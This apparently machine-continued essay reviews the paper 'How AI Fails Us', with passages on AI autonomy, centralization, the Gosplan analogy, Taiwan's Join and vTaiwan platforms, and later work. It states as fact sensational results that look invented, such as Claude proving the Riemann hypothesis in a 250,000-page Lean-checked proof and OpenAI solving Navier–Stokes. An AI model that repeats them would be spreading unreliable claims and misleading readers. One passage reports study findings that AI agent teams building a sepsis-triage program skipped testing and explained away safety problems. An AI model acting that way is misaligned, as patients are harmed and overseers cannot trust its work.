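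Then, in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, verified it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. People contributed less to an earlier, partial result on the same problem. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet the work, while the people overseeing it did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*.

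People mattered in the Navier–Stokes project mostly before the work began or at a few turning points, so it would be hard to argue from this case that intelligence needs people at every step. Mathematics is a favorable case for autonomy, however, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. No program can check whether a city has chosen the right housing policy, since that depends partly on what its residents want. The argument for involving people is much stronger for decisions like this, and it doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence.

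### More agents, worse results

Adding agents to a group often doesn't help, which is evidence against the view that intelligence is social in a way that makes groups reliably wiser. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted problems on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The network did worse than leading models working alone, mainly because most posts received no reply.

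Safety can suffer too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the task if missed. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Each patient treated cost $4,000 and each one sent home cost $500, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

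A single agent built on Anthropic's Mythos Preview put much more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

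Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one agent authority to enforce them.

A similar problem arises when each person has a separate agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such teams with one coordinator working for everybody, in settings where users had to share something scarce. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

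| Setting | One coordinator | One agent per person | One agent per person, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, given a suitable team leader |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92 | 81 | 97, with a leader and a known order of priority |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84 | 71 | 95, with stricter booking rules |

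In the shared-budget setting, larger teams also had more idle agents. As teams of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

The coordinator did better by default, which is a problem for anyone who prefers decentralization on principle. The last column is more favorable to pluralists. A team leader adds a little centralization, but the clinic needed only better rules, and with them separate agents beat the coordinator. That supports the idea that institutions matter, which Evans and his co-authors share with the 2021 paper.

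Diversity among agents can also help them complete more work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups running on Gemini completed about 5 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent's instructions included a different number, but giving all nine the same number made little difference. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, and even an arbitrary difference between them can stop them from interfering with each other.

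### From autonomy to centralization

Siddarth and colleagues expect the pursuit of autonomy to leave a small group in control of very large systems, because a machine looks more independent when fewer people contributed to it.

The Navier–Stokes project fits this description well. A few employees directed thousands of agents, and OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Few mathematics departments could afford a comparable project.

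The project also shows how a company that makes an AI model can become a rival to the people who use it. OpenAI began work after hearing rumors about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The pair had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

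The claim that power is becoming concentrated is more convincing than the proposed cause. A machine can run without people even if thousands of engineers built it, as a driverless car does, so a laboratory does not need to keep its staff small to prove that its system is autonomous. A simpler explanation is that training a leading model is very expensive and copying it is cheap, which favors a few large companies whatever they want the model to do. A company that sold only assistants for human workers would face the same costs.

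### OpenAI and Gosplan

To show how extreme the concentration had become, Siddarth and colleagues state that Microsoft, through OpenAI, invested $1 billion in a single year "in the development of GPT-3" by a staff of about 150. That is about $6.7 million per employee. They add that dividing Soviet investment in 1975 by the number of employees at Gosplan, the state planning agency, gives roughly the same ratio.

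"How AI Fails Us" gives no figures or source for Soviet investment or the number of people at Gosplan, so a reader cannot check the comparison. For the ratios to match, the Soviet Union would have had to invest about $6.7 billion for every 1,000 people at Gosplan.

The American half is also weakly supported, because the $1 billion was an investment in OpenAI as a company and the paper offers no evidence that all of it went into one model. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, cite the paper for the same example but say more carefully that Microsoft invested the money in OpenAI and that an even smaller team managed GPT-3. If only a tenth of the money had gone into GPT-3, the amount per person for a team of 150 would fall to about $670,000.

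Even an accurate ratio of dollars to employees would be a poor measure of power. An investment fund with 150 employees can easily manage more than $1 billion, yet people don't usually compare such funds to Gosplan. Siddarth and colleagues might reply that a fund spreads its money among companies that other people run. That is a reasonable distinction, but it depends on how much the employees control, which the ratio doesn't measure.

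### AI as central planning

The comparison with Gosplan is part of a broader analogy between Soviet planning and AI laboratories. Soviet planners could not see or act on all the details of a large economy, so many decisions fell to people lower down. When planners imposed narrow targets, the results could be disastrous. Siddarth and colleagues expect AI laboratories to fail in the same way, because their engineers are a small group of similar people who cannot know what everyone else knows.

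"How AI Fails Us" then rewrites two of the mission statements. OpenAI's becomes ensuring that "universal central planning", a command economy run by a technocratic elite, benefits all of humanity. Hassabis's slogan becomes a plan to solve central planning and trust the planners to use it to solve everything else.

The rewriting is memorable, but it assumes the similarity between AI and central planning that the paper needs to prove. Gosplan sent instructions to factories, whereas a chatbot mostly receives instructions, and a baker and a nurse who use the same model each supply local knowledge that its engineers lack. An AI company also cannot ban its competitors or force anyone to buy its product, and it can go bankrupt. The analogy would be much stronger if a few companies used AI to run large parts of the economy themselves.

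"How AI Fails Us" argues that central control is an illusion, but if so, AI companies should find it hard to keep the power it warns about. Both claims can be true, because a planner may have enough power to do great damage but too little knowledge to do good. Better information might help such a planner, but it would take rivals or a veto to restrain a competent one with bad aims.

### Money, rivals and open models

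Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year for the past decade. At that rate, a budget of $1 billion would reach nearly $100 billion in five years. They estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. That is far faster than chips have improved, but slower than the rate cited in "How AI Fails Us", which was a doubling every 3.4 months, or nearly twelvefold growth a year.

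Yet this spending has not ended competition. Several companies sell rival models, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1. A customer who dislikes one company's model can switch to another, whereas a Soviet factory had no alternative to Gosplan. But customers can choose only among the models that companies release, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model it had not released.

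Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is also falling, by at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a project that costs $4 million today would cost about $1,000 in six years, though by then the richest companies would probably be running something much larger.

Cheap copies of AI models spread the use of AI more than they spread control over its direction. Training a competitive open-weight model still takes a great deal of money, and the people who download it had no say in what it was built to do. A critic of centralization could therefore still object that a small number of companies choose which models exist.

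Wide access has its own dangers. Clifton and colleagues, who favor decentralized AI, concede that every additional person who votes on a dangerous discovery could leak it. They also doubt that large groups will reliably agree on how to handle risks, given how badly countries have coordinated on climate change. If an open-weight model can find new ways to break into computers, attackers don't need a leak to get it. They can download it as easily as defenders can, and the company that released it cannot take it back.

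## The plural alternative and the paper's influence

Siddarth and colleagues call their alternative to actually existing AI "digital plurality". They say it "resists pithy definition", because naming a single correct path would repeat the mistake they criticize. Instead they give three commitments, each replacing one they attribute to the AI companies. Complementarity, which replaces human competition, means technology should extend what people and organizations can already do. Participation, which replaces autonomy, means people should help set a technology's goals as well as pursue them. Mutualism, which replaces centralization, means many separate approaches should build on one another.

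One of the paper's examples is eBird, a citizen science project. Birdwatchers in almost every country have contributed more than a billion records, with help from an app that uses deep learning to identify birds. The records show in detail how bird populations move and change. eBird is a good example of complementarity but a weaker one of participation, since "How AI Fails Us" doesn't say whether birdwatchers have any influence over what the project studies.

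### How far to break with actually existing AI

Siddarth and colleagues sort existing work into three "lanes" by how much of the companies' vision it rejects. One lane covers work that rejects either competition or autonomy, which the table shows separately:

| What the work rejects | Examples |
|---|---|
| Neither competition nor autonomy, but it tries to limit the harm | AI ethics, AI safety, regulation, universal basic income |
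| Competition | AlphaFold, brain-computer interfaces, systems trained to complement a person's judgment |
| Autonomy | Copilot, payment for data, systems that keep a person involved |
| Both | Wikipedia, citizen science, participatory design, Taiwan's digital democracy |

"How AI Fails Us" groups related work loosely. It lists Eric Drexler's proposal to build many specialized AI services instead of one general agent with work that rejects competition, although the proposal comes from the AI safety literature.

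Siddarth and colleagues call standard work on AI ethics "crucial" if actually existing AI remains powerful, and credit it with exposing the vision's flaws. But they think anyone who accepts part of the vision ends up on the defensive, trying to contain something that seems inevitable. They compare ethics work to diversifying the aristocracy of prerevolutionary France, which would not have made aristocracy just. They also warn that it "may be inadvertently harmful" to the extent that it makes the whole enterprise look ethical.

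Safety researchers can reply that this depends on what the companies would do without them. If a laboratory would build the same model either way, removing the safety work only makes the model more dangerous. The work does net harm only if it makes the companies respectable enough to gain extra money or political tolerance, and the resulting harm outweighs the accidents the work prevents. Siddarth and colleagues offer no evidence on whether it does. Ethics researchers can add that their findings sometimes give regulators a reason to ban a product instead of legitimizing it.

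The warning is more persuasive when a laboratory employs the researchers, because the laboratory can advertise their work while ignoring their conclusions. It would help to know how often their findings have stopped or delayed a product.

### The history behind it

Siddarth and colleagues trace digital plurality to Norbert Wiener, a leader of cybernetics, which studied how different kinds of information processing interact. Wiener criticized the ideas behind the Turing test before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and follower of Wiener, argued for "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960 and later worked at the US military's research agency, where he funded the network that became the internet. Douglas Engelbart began a project to augment human intellect in 1962 and demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968. His audience included future leaders of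 Xerox PARC, a laboratory that employed sociologists and ethnographers and developed much of modern office computing. Apple brought PARC's ideas to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984.

This history is good evidence that computing can advance without aiming for human-level machines. It is less helpful on how to prevent centralization. The paper also connects Google's search engine and the early social networks to this tradition, but very large companies came to own both. It describes PLATO, an early computer network, as designed from the top down, yet PLATO's users went on to pilot instant messaging, message boards and multiplayer games. The intentions behind a technology therefore seem to be a poor guide to who will control it.

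### How Taiwan's platforms work

The paper's most ambitious example is Taiwan. Volunteers from g0v, a community of programmers and activists, helped protesters broadcast and document their occupation of the legislature in 2014. The government then sought g0v's help, and Audrey Tang, a g0v member, became digital minister. Tang commented on the paper and later wrote the book *Plurality* (2024) with Weyl.

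The g0v community built vTaiwan to work through policy disputes, such as how to regulate ride-hailing. Participants propose an issue, express opinions, reflect on them and then help shape legislation. They express their opinions on Polis, a tool that lets people post short statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that appeal across groups. It doesn't allow replies, and Tang told MIT Technology Review that this greatly reduces the motivation for trolls.

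Join, which the government runs, is simpler and covers more subjects. If a petition gets 5,000 signatures within 60 days, a government agency must respond within two months, according to the Taipei Times (2017). One petition, to move Taiwan from China's time zone to Japan's, got an official response, but Taiwan kept its time zone.

### Did half of Taiwan take part?

Siddarth and colleagues write that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million citizens have participated in the two platforms. Tang has made a similar claim about Join, but in a transcript on SayIt, Tang says Join counts more than half of citizens "as visitors". On another occasion Tang put the number at more than 10 million unique visitors, which could be as little as 43% of the population. Websites also often count a person who uses two devices as two visitors.

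"The Life of a Digital Democracy", a chapter of Tang and Weyl's book *Plurality*, reports that Join averages 11,000 visitors a day. If that average had held since Join opened in February 2015, the daily counts would have totaled about 27 million by the time the Harvard paper came out. Twelve million people could have produced that total by visiting on two or three days each, so the claim is possible if opening the website counts as participating.

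Far fewer people logged in. The National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of Join's members, found that people had logged in with 149,717 different email addresses between March and August 2020. That is about 0.6% of the population, though some people used more than one address. The total since 2015 must be higher, but it would have to be about 80 times as large to reach half the population.

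The council emailed a random sample of these members, and 1,754 of them, or 4.3%, completed the survey. About 82% had visited ten times or fewer. On their latest visit, 92% had come to support a petition, while only 15% had ever used the section for discussing government policies. People who answer such surveys are probably keener than average, so members overall may participate even less.

The survey also casts doubt on how representative Join's members are. Tang has said that people around 15 and around 65 participate the most, but only 2% of members in the survey were 60 or older, and 60% were between 20 and 39. About 76% had a university degree, compared with roughly 46% of Taiwan's internet users.

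Taking part in vTaiwan required more effort, and far fewer people did so. Plurality reports about 200,000 users at its peak, or 1% of the population. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list in 2020 and adds that not everyone on it took part. Individual discussions on Polis had drawn between 350 and 2,300 people.

The Harvard paper credits the two platforms with combining countrywide scale and deliberation. The records suggest that Join supplied most of the scale and vTaiwan most of the deliberation, which is much less impressive than achieving both at once.

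### What did participation change?

Plurality reports that vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues and that 80% of them led to legislative action. That is a good record for a volunteer project, although most of the issues were about regulating technology. Participation fell after the pandemic interrupted face-to-face meetings. The book also attributes the decline to the heavy demands on volunteers and the fact that the government had no duty to respond.

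In The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, a researcher who had once celebrated vTaiwan called it disappointing but said such failures are common. Madrid's platform attracted almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals, but only one proposal became policy.

Join does oblige the government to respond to petitions that reach a threshold, but few do. By September 2020, 210 of the 9,228 petitions submitted had reached it, or about 2.3%. In *影響臺灣電子提案通過成案門檻之因素*, Lin, Wang and Wang (2020) examined 504 petitions from 2016. Although anyone could use the platform, they found that petitions backed by an interest group were more likely to reach the threshold. Petitions that would burden many people were less likely to reach it.

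Even so, 51% of the members surveyed thought Join influenced policy, and 28% said that using it had increased their trust in the government. In *Towards a Model of Online Petition Signing Dynamics on the Join Platform*, Huang, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) called Join one of the world's most successful cases of people and government making policy together online. Taiwan is good evidence that a government can give people a regular way to put issues on its agenda, but weak evidence about what AI laboratories should build, because a petition website and a language model do such different jobs.

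### What the authors recommend

Siddarth and colleagues want technologists to reject the goal of automating human labor and to study how new technologies have affected jobs. They want companies to pay for the data and labor that go into AI, and to ensure fair working conditions throughout the supply chain. If data comes from a particular community, its members should have a collective say in the model and share any profits. Companies should also report how a technology is likely to concentrate wealth, resources and decision-making, alongside their environmental and social reports.

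"How AI Fails Us" doesn't suggest prices or say who would enforce its proposals. If a company divided $1 billion a year among a billion people whose writing had helped train its model, each would receive $1 a year. Individual payments might therefore matter less than collective bargaining, which could also win people some influence over the model.

Paying for data could also conflict with another of their aims, expanding the knowledge that anyone can use. Wikipedia is useful to so many people partly because nobody has to negotiate for its text. Siddarth and colleagues propose returning technologies built from shared data to the public as far as possible. This would reduce the conflict but leave companies with less revenue to share.

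Reporting on concentration is perhaps the easiest proposal to try. But it would need a measure, and "How AI Fails Us" warns at length about what happens when companies optimize measures. For example, a company could improve its score by dividing decisions among subsidiaries that all obey the same chief executive.

### Is it a program or only a list?

Blockchains, Wikipedia, bird records and Taiwanese petitions have little in common, and a skeptic could say the only thing they share is that none is an attempt to build AGI. Siddarth and colleagues themselves describe Wikipedia, PayPal and the cryptocurrency economy as in many ways "openly hostile" to each other. They would answer that they want variety, and that a research agenda doesn't need a single goal.

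That is a fair answer for a society, which can support many projects at once. It is less helpful to a funder, who has to turn most applicants away. The three commitments rule out some things, such as software that dismisses workers without letting them appeal, but they provide no way to choose between a project that strengthens participation and one that strengthens complementarity.

The authors also concede that they "cannot provide any empirical measure" of the collective value of plural approaches. They explain that existing research doesn't try to measure the kinds of value these projects create, but they say each project has its own evidence. They consider this enough to justify further work on the "hypothesis" that digital plurality offers a better direction. That conclusion is reasonable, but it supports funding more experiments and comparing the results. It does not yet support the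 abstract's stronger advice that researchers and funders redirect their focus away from general intelligence.

### Safety researchers who used the paper

"How AI Fails Us" seems to have attracted little attention on alignment researchers' forums, but some safety researchers used it. In *AI Systems of Concern* (2023), Matteucci, Avin and colleagues adopted its account of the dominant approach to AI as one that pursues autonomy and competition with humans. All four belonged to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival.

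Matteucci and colleagues worry about a group of traits they call "Property X", including agent-like behavior, long-range planning and an understanding of how to gain influence. They compare it to carbon emissions. Just as a country can safely generate a lot of electricity if its power stations emit little carbon, AI could become very capable without becoming dangerous if it had little Property X. They rated AlphaFold "none/low", ChatGPT "low/medium" and Gato, a DeepMind system that performs many kinds of tasks, "high".

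Matteucci and colleagues present digital plurality as one of several ways to get most of AI's benefits without much Property X, but note that "How AI Fails Us" offers no "futuristic vision" of it. They use the critique to argue for limits on what companies may develop, which partly answers the charge that safety work legitimizes the companies' goals.

They also acknowledged that limiting Property X has a downside, which the Harvard paper largely passes over. They expected the loss to be greatest in areas such as military operations, long-term strategy and autonomous scientific discovery. Thousands of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, which suggests that the loss to science could be considerable.

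### What the authors did next

Acemoglu's work on pro-worker AI and Evans's essay on AI societies continue parts of the argument. Jordan has developed its economic side in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), which argues that a language model resembles a culture as much as a person because it combines contributions from a vast number of people. He thinks AI systems will increasingly work like markets, and that their designers should consider what each participant knows and wants.

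In one of his examples, a buyer must decide which products to accept from suppliers who know more about the products' quality. Suppose a supplier pays $10 to have a product tested and earns $100 if it passes. If a bad product has a 5% chance of passing, the supplier loses $5 on average by submitting it. If a good one has an 80% chance, the supplier gains $70 on average. The right terms thus lead suppliers to reveal what they know through which products they submit.

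Jordan applies similar thinking to creative work. He describes United Masters, a music company that matches musicians with brands and pays the musicians when a brand uses their songs. It has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, and Jordan, who sits on its board, cites it as an example of an AI system that has created jobs.

This adds a mechanism that the call to reward people for their data lacked in 2021. However, a musician paid through such a market can refuse a deal but cannot vote on how the market works, whereas "How AI Fails Us" called for people to help choose a technology's goals. Jordan does not cite the paper, so his article is better evidence of how his own thinking developed than of the paper's influence.

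Weyl and Tang's book, *Plurality*, is closer to the original program. For example, it describes how Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon uses quadratic voting to help select projects. One vote for a project takes one credit, two take four and three take nine, so people can show how strongly they feel but use up their credits quickly when they do. The book also cites Taiwan's economic growth, which averaged 3% a year over a decade, compared with less than 2% in rich countries overall. *Plurality* concedes that tracing the causal effects of so many programs is beyond its scope. Taiwan's semiconductor industry is an obvious alternative explanation for the growth.

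In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), Allen and several colleagues argued that governments should manage AI's risks and also invest in public goods and democracy.

Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic in 2023 to ask about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, the tool from vTaiwan, to vote on proposed rules and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They then trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own list.

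About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution in a test of stereotypes across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

The experiment showed that public input can shape a model without making it less capable. The public had limited power, though, because Anthropic still controlled the training and decided which models to release. The paper's warning about legitimation also applies, because a company could use such an exercise to make its other decisions look more democratic than they are.

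### Agreement without influence

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They recommend specific goals, a plurality of approaches and a larger role for excluded communities. They also suggest spreading computing resources more evenly across different goals instead of investing most of them in AGI. They cite other research by Evans but not the Harvard paper, so the similarity is not necessarily a sign of influence.

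They add an example to the complaint about defining intelligence by economic value. According to news reports they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A machine could meet that standard without being general, and competition could keep prices too low for even a very general machine to meet it.

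Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether a better definition of AGI would solve the problem and admit that they cannot rule this out. They still prefer many goals to one, partly because they think the term "AGI" encourages hype however carefully researchers define it.

The leading laboratories have not taken this advice, and they still say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. There is also no clear case of a law, funder or company adopting the Harvard paper's recommendations because of it. Apart from Anthropic's experiment, the closest any laboratory has come may be OpenAI's 2023 program on democratic input to AI, in which vTaiwan took part. The program invited people to discuss how AI should behave, a much smaller concession than letting them decide whether a company should pursue AGI.
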